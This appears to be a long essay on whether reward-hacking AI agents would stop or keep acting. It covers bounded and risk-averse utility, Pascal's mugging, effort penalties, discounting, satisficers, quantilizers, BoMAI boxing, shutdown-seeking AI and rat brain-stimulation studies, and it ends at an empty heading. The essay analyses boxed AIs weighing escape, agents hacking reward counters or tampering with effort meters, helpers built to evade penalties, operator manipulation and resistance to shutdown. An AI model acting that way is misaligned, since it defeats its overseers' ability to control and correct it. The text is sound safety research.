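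People are usually cautious with large stakes. Bostrom writes, in a passage from his book quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, that a person typically won't bet all her capital on an even chance of doubling it. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon proposes giving machines the same caution. The talk begins with a young AI in a box that is considering an escape and puts its chances of success at 80 percent. With linear utility, it would stay only if its owners offered it more than 80 percent of what it could get outside. With a utility function that levels off early, a much smaller offer could be worth more to it than trying to escape.

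Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to value each additional amount of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have bad goals, people could often pay it not to rebel.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tries to instil this attitude in language models with short first-person statements about how they value resources. Some of the statements include a formula, u(x) = −e^(−αx), where x is a change in resources and α sets how quickly utility levels off. With α at 0.01, this is the second function in the table of shapes minus 1, and subtracting 1 from every utility doesn't affect any choice. On the table's scale, a certain $40 is worth 0.330 and the even chance of $100 is worth 0.316, so the agent takes the $40. The agent should still take some gambles. In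 one of the paper's examples, the right choice is a 75 percent chance of $600 over a certain $5, and the gamble also has the higher utility, at 0.748 against 0.049 on the same scale.

The same formula makes the agent extremely cautious once it has a few hundred dollars. With $461, its utility is 0.99, so it would turn down a gamble with a 98 percent chance of winning a trillion dollars and a 2 percent chance of losing everything. This caution would make the agent safe in one respect but bad at managing an investment fund.

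It is hard to confirm that a trained model has a bounded utility function. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* explains that developers can feasibly train models only on low-stakes gambles, while safety depends on what the models do when the stakes are astronomically high. Two utility functions can lead to the same choices at low stakes but completely different ones at astronomical stakes. Suppose we add one trillionth of x, the amount in dollars, to the cautious, bounded function. At $600 the addition is worth 0.0000000006, which is too small for any training example to reveal. At a quadrillion dollars it is worth 1,000. An agent with $461 would then stake everything on a 0.1 percent chance of a quadrillion dollars, even though it had made the cautious choice in every test.

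### Number formats and memory

A computer stores a reward signal as a number in a register, and the size of the register limits how large that number can be. The largest unsigned integer that N bits can hold is 2^N − 1, which is 255 for 8 bits and 65,535 for 16 bits. Each additional bit roughly doubles the maximum.

If an agent values the number itself and can extend the register, its utility grows exponentially with its memory, which is why Yampolskiy's machine turns the universe into storage. This agent is also much more reckless than the linear agent above. If its register is full, adding ten bits would make its reward about 1,024 times as large, so it would risk everything for a roughly 0.1 percent chance of success. To add 1,000 bits (125 bytes), it would accept a chance of about one in 10^301. Physics presumably limits how much memory the agent could build, so its utility is bounded,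 but the bound is too high to make the agent cautious.

If rewards are stored in a fixed number format, the maximum is within reach. AIXIjs includes a demonstration in which an agent searches a maze for a reward dispenser, and one square lets it modify its own sensors. After the modification, every observation comes with a reward equal to the largest safe integer in JavaScript, 2^53 − 1 (about 9 × 10^15). Dispensers in the other experiments give a reward of 100. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches normally until the special square is within that range, then heads straight for it. Aslanides writes that afterwards "every action is bliss", and the agent has no incentive to do anything useful.

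This looks like what the Lebowski theorem predicts, but the maze makes that outcome easy to produce. Nobody in the maze can repair the agent's sensors, so the agent can't lose its maximum reward, and no action is better than any other. The reward also can't go any higher, because the experimenter chose the limit. That limit is JavaScript's largest "safe" integer, meaning the language can represent every whole number up to it exactly. JavaScript can also store much larger numbers, up to about 1.8 × 10^308, but with gaps between them.

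Whether a more capable agent would go beyond its number format depends on what it values. If its utility is the reading of a particular 53-bit register, it gains nothing from a larger number stored elsewhere. If it values the size of the number in any format, the 53 bits limit its utility, so it has a reason to rewrite the program. Both agents would have behaved identically until the register was full.

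Rounding can also make two options tie exactly when their true values differ. Suppose the ten-paperclip machine stores its probability of success as an ordinary JavaScript number. After 15 checks, the true probability is 1 minus 10^−17, which the format rounds to exactly 1. The machine would then calculate that another check was worth nothing. If it stored its probability of failure instead, it could continue for hundreds more checks, because the format can represent much smaller differences from 0 than from 1.

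Aslanides mentions a similar effect in an agent that acts on the simplest theory it hasn't completely ruled out. In a maze with an unreliable dispenser, this agent sat on an empty square for the whole simulation because the probability it assigned to the dispenser being there kept shrinking but never reached zero. Aslanides notes that in a longer run, the computer would eventually round the probability to zero and the agent would move on. Designers could hardly rely on such rounding to stop an agent that can rewrite its own arithmetic.

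### Infinite rewards

Menezes's puzzle program gave itself a reward of infinity. Under ordinary arithmetic with infinity, the program then has no reason to choose one action over another. One percent of infinity is still infinity, so a plan with a 1 percent chance of infinite reward has the same expected reward as a plan that is certain to get it. An infinite reward for one day also equals an infinite reward for a million days, so the program has no reason to protect its reward.

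An agent's options may all tie even before it hacks its reward. Menezes's program knew exactly what each of its options would do, but an agent in the real world would have to allow for accidents, such as a stray particle flipping the right bits in its memory. If it gives every plan some chance, however small, of an infinite reward, then every plan has infinite expected utility, and the agent has no more reason to hack its reward than to do its job.

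The result changes if utility is measured with the Levi-Civita numbers, as Heinisch suggests in *Universal agents and utility functions*. These numbers include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities that can still be compared, so 99 percent of an infinite quantity is more than 1 percent of it. The agent would then prefer the more reliable hack and want to guard it afterwards, much as it would with a finite reward.

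An infinite utility can also be a maximum. The economist Robert Aumann argued against unbounded utility functions because they imply that, for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would make a gamble better than a long and happy life. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* argues that this counts against unbounded utility but not against infinite utility. If a long and happy life has infinite utility and nothing is better, no prize would make it worth gambling away.

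### Pascal's mugging and undefined expected utility

Pascal's mugging, named by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a better-known relative of Aumann's gamble. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, and promises to bring back something much more valuable the next day. Suppose the wallet is worth 10 units of utility and Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10^15 that the mugger will keep his word. If the mugger promises 10^17 units, the promise has an expected value of 100 units, which is more than the wallet is worth. If Pascal is more sceptical, the mugger can promise more to compensate.

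In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a reward so large that handing it over has positive expected value, even though the promise is almost certainly false. A mugger could exploit a machine that valued an unlimited reward number in the same way, by promising to write an enormous number into its register if it opened a door. A bound on utility prevents this. If Pascal's utility can't rise by more than 1 and his wallet is worth 0.0001, a promise that he thinks has one chance in 10^15 of coming true isn't worth the wallet, because his expected gain is at most 10^-15.

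An agent without a bound might escape if its doubts grew as fast as the promises. If it thought that a promise of twice as much was less than half as likely to come true, a larger promise would be worth less. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves that this is impossible for a broad class of agents. The agent sends an input to an unknown environment and receives a number, which determines its utility. It gives some probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen so far, and a program can calculate a minimum for each of these probabilities. The proof shows that the agent's expected utility doesn't settle on any value:

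1. Put all possible programs in a numbered list. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces.
2. B(n) outgrows everything a program can calculate. For any computable function, B(n) is larger for infinitely many values of n.
3. For each record-breaking program, construct a theory of the environment that fits all the evidence and has a utility at least as large as the record. The theory is only slightly more complicated than the program.
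4. Since the minimum probability of each theory is computable, so is 1 divided by that minimum. B(n) therefore exceeds it infinitely often, and each time it does, the theory's probability multiplied by its utility is at least 1.
5. Expected utility is the sum of all these products. A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more never converges.

A very short description can specify a very large number, so the agent can't dismiss a simple theory as wildly improbable just because it involves an enormous reward. A computable utility function has a definite expected value for such an agent if and only if the function is bounded.

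*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act over time. If the agent's perceptions can push its utility arbitrarily high, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If they can also push it arbitrarily low, the expected utility is always undefined. In either case, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between hacking its reward, guarding it and doing its job.

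The 2009 proof assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc considers this perhaps the most questionable assumption, and compares it to supposing that a person cares about perceiving family and friends rather than about the people themselves. The assumption, though odd for a person, fits a reward-seeking agent well. De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the proof's conclusion, such as considering fewer theories of the environment or using a utility function that no program can calculate. The simplest is to use a bounded utility function.

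The function needs a lower bound as well as an upper bound. The set-point function in the table has a maximum of 0 but no minimum, so a mugger who couldn't tempt that agent with a promise could still threaten it by saying he would make enough paperclips.

Heinisch points out that if a real machine had a limited range of possible inputs and looked a limited distance ahead, its expected utility would always be finite, even if its utility function had no bound in general. In practice, very unlikely outcomes with huge payoffs may still dominate its decisions.

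Something like Pascal's mugging may have happened in AIXIjs to one of the two agents that wanted unpredictable observations. One agent measured surprise on a bounded scale, and the other used a scale with no upper limit. When both had to learn about each square separately, the bounded agent visited about 87 percent of the maze and the unbounded agent about 73 percent. Aslanides attributes this to the unbounded agent's tendency to chase "vanishing probabilities". The planning software requires a range of possible utilities, which an unbounded function doesn't have, so the range had to be estimated. If the estimate was too low, the agent overvalued very unlikely observations. If it was too high, the agent planned badly for a different reason. The experiment doesn't separate these two errors, so it is better evidence that unbounded utility is hard to plan with than that Pascal's mugging happens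 in practice.

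## When would a capable agent stop?

The words "bother" and "harder" in Bach's joke imply that the agent has a reason to avoid effort. A machine doesn't tire as people do, so it has such a reason only if its designers penalize effort or if the effort uses up something it needs for another goal.

Suppose a hard task would earn a machine a reward of 100 for 30 units of effort. A hack would earn only 90, because of a fault in the reward counter, but would take one unit. If effort doesn't reduce the machine's utility, it does the hard task. If each unit of effort reduces its utility by one, the task is worth 70 and the hack 89, so it hacks. Penalizing effort can therefore lead a machine to avoid hard tasks, and can also lead it to stop altogether.

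### A price on checking

The ten-paperclip machine never finished checking its work because its checks were free. Suppose that each check now costs it 0.001 units of utility.

| Check | Gain in the probability of ten good paperclips | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Second | 0.0009 | 0.001 | −0.0001 |

The machine does the first check and then stops, with a probability of 0.999 that it has succeeded. It isn't satiated, since it would still gain from another check if there were no penalty for checking, but the penalty is larger than the gain from any further check. A much smaller penalty delays the stop only slightly, because each check gains only a tenth as much as the one before. With a penalty of a millionth of a unit per check, the machine does four checks.

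Any penalty on effort, however small, also breaks exact ties between acting and doing nothing. A machine that is certain of keeping the highest possible utility will then sit still rather than do something that gains it nothing, such as painting the factory blue.

A penalty for effort makes the agent stop here because its gains shrink. If a machine gains one unit of utility from every paperclip and loses 0.001 for the effort of making it, it never stops. If its utility is instead 1 − e^(−x/100), where x is the number of paperclips, the first one adds about 0.01 and each later one adds about 1 percent less than the one before. With the same effort penalty, this machine stops at about 230 paperclips.

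### Effort that the price leaves out

Suppose the designers penalize the ten-paperclip machine for its own checks, but not for checks by anything it builds. Building a helper reduces its reward by 0.0005, but the helper can then check the paperclips any number of times without further penalty. The machine gains up to 0.01 − 0.0005 = 0.0095 this way, compared with 0.008 from doing one check itself. So it builds the helper and then does nothing more, while the helper builds the microscope, the laboratory and the mine.

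A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 forum post by Armstrong, thinks the real problem with agents that are supposed to stop is that building a "minion" to gather resources without limit is often an easy way to reach a limited goal. Even if the agent stops once it reaches its goal, the minion can carry on unsupervised.

Designers could penalize the machine for its helpers' work too, but they would have to define "helper" to cover a copy of the machine, a program it wrote, a company it hired and perhaps a person it persuaded. They would also have to measure that work, and a reward-seeking machine that can tamper with its reward counter may be able to tamper with an effort meter as well. A penalty for tampering itself can help, and in one experiment it got a small trained agent to return to its task.

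An agent with several goals already has a reason to leave the paperclips alone at some point, because checking them takes time away from its other goals. But it would stop only to work on those.

### Discounting and impatience

An agent's discount factor is the weight it gives to a reward one step away, compared with the same reward now. Suppose an agent has hacked its reward and receives 1 at every step, but has a 0.1 percent chance at each step of losing its reward for good. How much it would give up to remove this danger depends on its discount factor.

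Let γ be the discount factor. If the reward is safe, its value is

1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ)

If the danger remains, the agent receives a later reward only if it has survived every earlier step. Each step therefore multiplies the expected value by 0.999γ instead of γ, and the total is 1/(1 − 0.999γ). The difference between this total and the total without the danger is the most reward the agent would give up for complete protection.

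| Discount factor | Value if safe | Value with the danger | Value of removing the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.998 | 0.002 |

If protection requires giving up one step's reward, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 will protect itself, while an agent with a factor of 0.9 will accept the danger. Delay widens the gap. If the protection would take 100 steps to build, it is worth about 3.0 steps' reward to the more patient agent and about two millionths of a step's reward to the other. *The Shutdown Problem* similarly concludes that the more patient an agent with an off switch is, the more it will give up to influence whether someone presses the switch.

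Discounting alone doesn't make an agent stop. It reduces how much the agent will give up for protection, so it matters only if the agent has to give something up. If protection is available at once and requires no sacrifice, even the least patient agent in the table takes it, because a benefit of 0.002 is better than none.

Impatience also makes an agent less useful. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away is worth only 0.00003 of an immediate one, so the agent would seldom start a long project. It is also more inclined to hack its reward regardless of the consequences. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 a day indefinitely, while an unprotected hack earns 1 a day for ten days before the owners wipe the agent. At a discount factor of 0.9, honest work is worth 8 and the hack about 6.5. At 0.8, honest work is worth 4 and the hack about 4.5, so the agent hacks its reward even though it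 knows it will be wiped. A very impatient agent that dislikes effort is probably the closest match to the machine in Bach's joke.

### Satisficing

Designers could instead give the agent a rule for stopping. The economist Herbert Simon introduced one in the 1950s as a description of how people choose. His 1956 paper analysed the sale of a house, as he recalled in his 1978 Nobel lecture. If one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be any amount from $200,000 to $300,000, and each week of waiting costs the seller $2,000, the best policy is to accept the first offer of $280,000 or more. When the seller has an offer of $280,000, the next one has a 20 percent chance of being higher, and a higher offer would add $10,000 on average. The expected gain from waiting another week is 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000, which equals the cost.

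This is the same reasoning that stopped the ten-paperclip machine after one check. Simon objected that people facing complicated decisions can't estimate what they would gain or lose by searching further. He suggested that they form an aspiration, an idea of how good an option they ought to find, and take the first option that meets it. He called this satisficing, and an agent that does it is a satisficer. A seller who simply aspires to $280,000 will act just like one who has done the calculation. Simon thought that aspirations might approach the best level over time, because they rise when good options are plentiful and fall when good options are scarce.

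A seller who aspires to $310,000 will never sell. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* studies this problem in a simple learning rule. To score each action, the rule subtracts the aspiration from the action's average result, then multiplies the difference by the action's share of past trials. Suppose an agent has used lever A in 80 percent of its trials and lever B in 20 percent, and aspires to a payoff of 0.6.

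- If both levers pay 0.7 on average, A scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B scores 0.02. The agent stays with A.
- If both pay 0.5, A scores 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 and B scores −0.02. The agent switches to B.

The agent therefore sticks to its habits when it succeeds and looks for something else when it fails. If neither lever can meet its aspiration, it keeps switching and never settles. Even when it settles, it keeps pulling a lever, because satisficing ends only the search for a better option. A highly capable agent might also find good options everywhere, and if its aspirations rose as people's do, it would not stay satisfied for long.

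### Can a satisficer remain one?

Armstrong argues in a post that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may turn itself into a maximiser, an agent that always looks for the best option. In his example, a satisficer values each paperclip equally and accepts any plan that gives it an expected total of at least 9. It meets this target once it is 90 percent sure it has built ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. But a maximiser with the same utility function would do at least as well in expectation. So if the satisficer could reach its target by a complicated plan, it could also reach it by becoming a maximiser and letting the maximiser do the planning. This may be the simplest option for an agent that can easily change its own code.

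Commenters object that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to become a maximiser. Armstrong's argument mostly holds despite this objection, because it requires only that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable option. A satisficer has no preference among acceptable options, so its goal doesn't rule this one out. How often a satisficer would become a maximiser depends on how it breaks ties.

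In some situations the satisficer does have a reason to become a maximiser. One commenter imagines Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one before the toss. Another commenter points out that she could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy in advance instead of one move at a time. But she would then choose the same strategy as a maximiser.

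The argument depends on whether the designers apply the threshold to the expected number of paperclips or to the utility of each outcome. Armstrong's satisficer compares its expected number of paperclips with 9. It would accept a gamble with one chance in 10^100 of producing 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10, even though it would almost certainly get nothing. If the designers instead capped the utility of each outcome at 9, so that extra paperclips added nothing, the agent would reject the gamble and make nine paperclips. It would also gain nothing from a rewrite that only helped it make more. Armstrong replies that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. It would have the same reason as the ten-paperclip machine to keep checking.

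One could also require the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold at all times. Commenters on the post note that the agent might then reach the threshold and blind itself or switch itself off, because its expectations can't fall if it never learns anything new. The agent would then have stopped, although its owners might have preferred one that could still notice damage to the paperclips.

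Low ambitions don't necessarily keep an agent from seeking power, either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorem to satisficers. In one example from the paper, three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and a satisficer picks at random among those worth at least 3. Two of the outcomes form a group. In two of the six possible orders, both acceptable outcomes are in the group, so the satisficer always ends up there. In the other four, it ends up there half the time. The average is two-thirds, which is also the group's share of the outcomes. Thorstad's objection about Dreamland applies here too.

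### Quantilizers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor designed an agent that is less free than a satisficer to choose strange plans. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls it a quantilizer. Designers start with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that sorts the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top q of this distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth.

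Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a person doing the job would try to seize control of the factory, and that this plan has the highest expected utility. A maximiser would choose it every time. A 0.1-quantilizer discards the lower nine-tenths of the distribution, which makes each remaining action ten times as likely as before, so it tries to seize control one time in 100,000. More generally, if no action has a negative cost, the expected cost of using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of sampling from the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is 100 times. Taylor shows that no other strategy with the same limit on costs achieves higher expected utility.

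Quantilizing also addresses Armstrong's argument. Handing the job to a maximiser may be an excellent way to reach a target, but few people would do it, so a quantilizer that imitates people would seldom do it either.

Whether a quantilizer stops depends on what people would do. If nine people in ten would check ten paperclips once or twice, and the tenth would check them three times or more, a 0.1-quantilizer that valued certainty would check them at least three times. If 2 percent of people would edit their own reward counter given the chance, a reward-seeking 0.1-quantilizer could do so up to 20 percent of the time. *When to use quantilization* notes that the method assumes designers may forget to penalise some mistakes, but not the ones they often make themselves.

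MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that the choice of base distribution matters a great deal and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. To see why, suppose a harmful plan takes five unusual steps, and a person would take each with a probability of 1 in 100. The chance of a person completing the plan is one in ten billion. A 0.1-quantilizer that chose each step separately could take each with a probability of 1 in 10, which makes the whole plan 100,000 times as likely. Choosing an entire plan at once would restore the tenfold limit, but the designers would then need a base distribution over entire plans.

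### An agent that counts only one episode

Satisficers and quantilizers both still have a motive to protect their future reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) try to remove that motive with BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). This agent pursues only the reward in its current episode, a session with a fixed maximum number of steps.

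BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Before the door can open, the episode ends automatically and any remaining steps receive a reward of 0. If BoMAI persuaded the operator to take over a power station for it, the operator would have to leave the room first. By then, all the rewards BoMAI maximizes would be settled, so controlling the power station couldn't increase them.

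When an episode has a fixed end, removing a danger is worth less as the end approaches, unlike under discounting. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with a reward of 1 each and the same 0.1 percent danger per step. Removing the danger is worth about 4.8 at the start, about 0.04 with ten steps to go, and nothing on the last step. Ring and Orseau's agents never reached a last step, because their window moved forward with them.

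Inside the room, BoMAI still has an incentive to keep the operator from opening the door early, and it is rewarded for convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues don't regard this as an existential danger, because people can discover a bad answer and try again. They suggest using a later episode to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal. That seems reasonable for most questions, though a convincing but faulty design could do a lot of damage if someone built it before finding the fault.

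A more basic problem is that the reward is ambiguous, as Cohen illustrated with the magic box. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, so BoMAI might take its reward to be either the number the operator typed or the number in the memory cell. In the second case, it could try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the cell.

Cohen and colleagues propose making BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory in which outside events affect the current rewards must track the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory. If each extra memory cell halved a theory's initial weight, a theory that needed 20 more cells would start with about a millionth of the weight. They prove that, with a severe enough memory penalty, BoMAI will very probably come to use only theories that give it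 no reason to influence the outside world.

The proof assumes that the unwanted theories need more memory and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The guarantee applies only in the long run, so BoMAI could have dangerous beliefs before then. The agent would also need an impossible amount of computing power, since it has to consider simulations of the entire world. The design is best understood as a proof that, under these assumptions, an agent can be highly intelligent and still have no use for power outside its room.

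### An agent that wants to be switched off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the sole final goal of being shut down, with obstacles put in the way by its designers. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer to open it once the AI had completed some tasks. If the AI learned to hack the lock, it would open the safe and switch itself off, so the safe would act as a tripwire.

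Goldstein and Robinson use "entrenchment" for behaviour like the ten-paperclip machine's endless checking. An AI that has shut down can't entrench. An AI also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, at least if shutting down means ceasing to exist, because anything with a belief must exist. Goals with a deadline may have a similar advantage, since there is nothing more to do after the deadline, but an AI unsure of the date might carry on.

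The best-known objection is that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI that is supposed to produce cute pictures of animals but produces disturbing ones instead. They reply that people could switch it off and try again with better obstacles. One improvement would be a slow shutdown that first reduces the AI's computing power until it can no longer misbehave, without fulfilling its goal of being fully shut down. This works if the early misbehaviour is only annoying, but it would be much less reassuring if the AI made a serious threat as the quickest way to get people's attention.

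An AI might also try to disempower people before shutting itself down if it thought it might not get another chance after a failed attempt. Goldstein and Robinson expect a straightforward attempt to be more reliable, and people who noticed the AI's plan could let it shut down. But an AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown might set up defences against being permanently disabled while it was off. And if training had taught it to value the number of times it shut down, it would have a reason to restart so that it could shut down again.

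An AI told to make paperclips before it can shut down might also create a danger by building other AIs to make them. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make these helpers safe because it would worry, as human designers do, that they might misbehave. This reply seems weak because the AI has a reason to stop its helpers from interfering with its shutdown, but no reason to care what they do to anyone else once it is off.

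If the AI can overcome every obstacle, it will shut down at once and do no work. Goldstein and Robinson see this as a useful warning to its designers. However, they accept that some firms would have reason to reject a safety method that makes AI less useful, and that those firms would build agents with other goals.

### When stopping is optimal

The table lists the conditions under which stopping is the best choice by the agent's own standards. It leaves out satisficers, for which stopping is merely acceptable, and quantilizers, which are merely likely to stop when people would too.

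| Condition | Why the agent stops | What could keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| It is certain to keep the highest utility it can have, and effort has a price | Acting costs something and gains nothing | A doubt that is worth the effort of reducing |
| Each further improvement is worth less than the effort it takes | No available action is worth its price | A helper whose work the price leaves out |
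| It discounts the future steeply, and protecting its reward takes effort | The protection costs more than the future rewards it would save | Cheaper protection or a higher discount factor |
| It counts rewards only up to a fixed time, that time has passed, and effort has a price | Nothing it does can change its return | A belief that someone could still alter the recorded rewards |
| Its only goal is to be off, and it can reliably switch itself off | Stopping achieves the goal | An obstacle to shutdown, or a fear that someone will switch it back on |

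## Experiments on animals and small trained agents

The rats that inspired the idea of wireheading neglected other needs and worked extremely hard for brain stimulation. They are usually cited as evidence that a creature with access to its own reward will lose interest in everything else. Because they kept working, they are poor evidence for the last step of the Lebowski argument, in which the agent takes its reward and stops. Some small artificial agents look more like the idle machine in that argument, but for a different reason.

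### Rats that stimulated their own brains

The research began by chance. According to a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), James Olds was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a rat in an open field. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, let rats control an electric current to their own brains. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the procedure. Each rat was in a box with a large lever. For three hours, pressing the lever turned the current on, and for the next 30 minutes pressing it had no effect. The experimenters recorded whether the rat pressed at least once in each 30-second interval. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced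 by Electrical Stimulation* reports that rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region just above the hypothalamus, spent 75 to 92 percent of the time responding when the lever worked and 6 to 21 percent when it didn't.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviewed the experiments that followed. Each time a rat stepped on a pedal, it received at most half a second of current, and it had to let go and press again to get more. Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With current, the rate depended on where the electrode was. It was about 200 presses an hour at the front of the forebrain, often about 5,000 at the back of the hypothalamus, and as high as 7,000, or nearly two a second, in part of the midbrain.

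Olds considered that the rats might not want the stimulation and might be pressing the pedal compulsively because they were shut in a small box with it. To test this, he put the pedal at the end of a maze. Rats running for stimulation learned the route almost as fast as rats running for food, though both groups had gone 24 hours without eating. The stimulation group's first run of each day was the most informative, because they had not yet had any current that day. That run took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three, so the rats evidently remembered the stimulation and went to get it.

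Another experiment measured how much pain rats would endure for stimulation. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. The experimenters increased the shock to its feet until it refused to cross. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain for the stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours would put up with for food. So the rats wanted the stimulation enough to do something hard for it, whereas the Lebowski theorem would suggest that it attracted them because it was easy to get.

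Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave hungry rats a choice between pressing a lever for food and pressing one for brain stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose stimulation to the point of starvation. The wirehead in Niven's story also starved while being stimulated, but the rats had to keep pressing the lever to receive the stimulation.

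### Did the rats ever have enough?

Olds tested whether rats would tire of pressing a pedal that stimulated their brains through an electrode. When they had the pedal for an hour a day, they usually pressed at the same rate throughout the hour and for as many months as he tested them. He also left some rats with the pedal for 48 hours. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Olds found what he called genuine satiation in rats with electrodes in the forebrain, but nothing like it with hypothalamic electrodes. One forebrain rat that pressed 1,000 times in its daily hour pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for a whole day. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, a much later mouse experiment, used laser light to activate neurons that release dopamine,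 and also found no effect of satiety on how much the mice pressed.

Whether an animal could be satiated therefore depended on which part of its reward system the experimenters had wired to the pedal, so results from the most famous rats may not generalize to all wireheading agents.

The apparatus also made it impossible for a rat to keep receiving its reward while it rested. The paperclip machine changes its counter once, and the counter stays at 100 until someone resets it. A rat's current stopped after half a second, as if the counter fell back to zero almost immediately. We don't know what the rats would have done if one press had kept the current on.

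Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* describes an experiment in which Stein and Ray let rats choose the strength of the current. Each press of one lever gave a pulse and made the current slightly stronger, while each press of the other gave the same pulse and made it slightly weaker. Two rats switched between the levers, one for four hours and the other for six, and kept the current within a narrow range. They seem to have preferred a particular strength rather than as much current as possible, but they had to keep pressing the levers to maintain it. Their behavior resembles that of an agent with a set point. Another explanation is that a stronger current spread to nearby areas where stimulation is unpleasant, as Olds had found in part of the hypothalamus.

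The results also undermined the theory, held by many psychologists, that reward is nothing more than the reduction of a drive such as hunger. On this theory, an animal without needs has no reason to act. Olds later wrote that animals work to turn on brain stimulation as well as to turn off discomfort. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every rat that ate when its lateral hypothalamus was stimulated also stimulated itself there at a high rate. If the stimulation had been rewarding simply because it reduced hunger, it should have stopped the rats from eating.

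The rats' behavior is closer to the prediction that an agent with access to its reward will hack it and stay active than to the other two. But all their activity went into getting more stimulation. The rats had no way to protect the pedal from the experimenters, so the experiments don't show whether a more capable animal would have tried.

### Agents with needs

A programmer can make drive reduction true of an artificial agent by writing it into the reward, even if it is the wrong theory of rats. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) does this in two small grid games. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares and chooses among seven actions at each step. It earns a task reward of up to 1 for solving the game,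 with more for finishing sooner, and nothing if it fails.

The agent also has three needs: to explore, to grasp things and to open things. Each need is a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. In DoorKey, seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, picking something up sets the need to grasp to zero, and opening or closing the door does the same for the need to open. Metoyer defines the agent's drive, D, as the sum of the squares of the three needs, so D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent receives a satisfaction reward equal to the fall in D, or a negative reward if D rises.

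No policy can earn more than 0.75 in satisfaction rewards, because nearly all the terms cancel when we add them up over an episode of T steps:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + ... + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The final drive, D_T, can't be less than zero, so the total can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75. Discounting doesn't help the agent get around this. With a discount factor γ, the total becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + ... + γ^(T−2)D_T−1) − γ^(T−1)D_T

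which is again 0.75 minus amounts that can't be negative.

The seventh action normally does nothing, but in some runs Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero, which gave the agent a way to wirehead. An agent that resets its needs on the first step immediately earns 0.75. If each need then grows to 0.2, the drive rises to 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, and the agent loses 0.12. A second reset earns this back and returns the total to 0.75, but no number of further resets can raise it higher.

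### What the reset did

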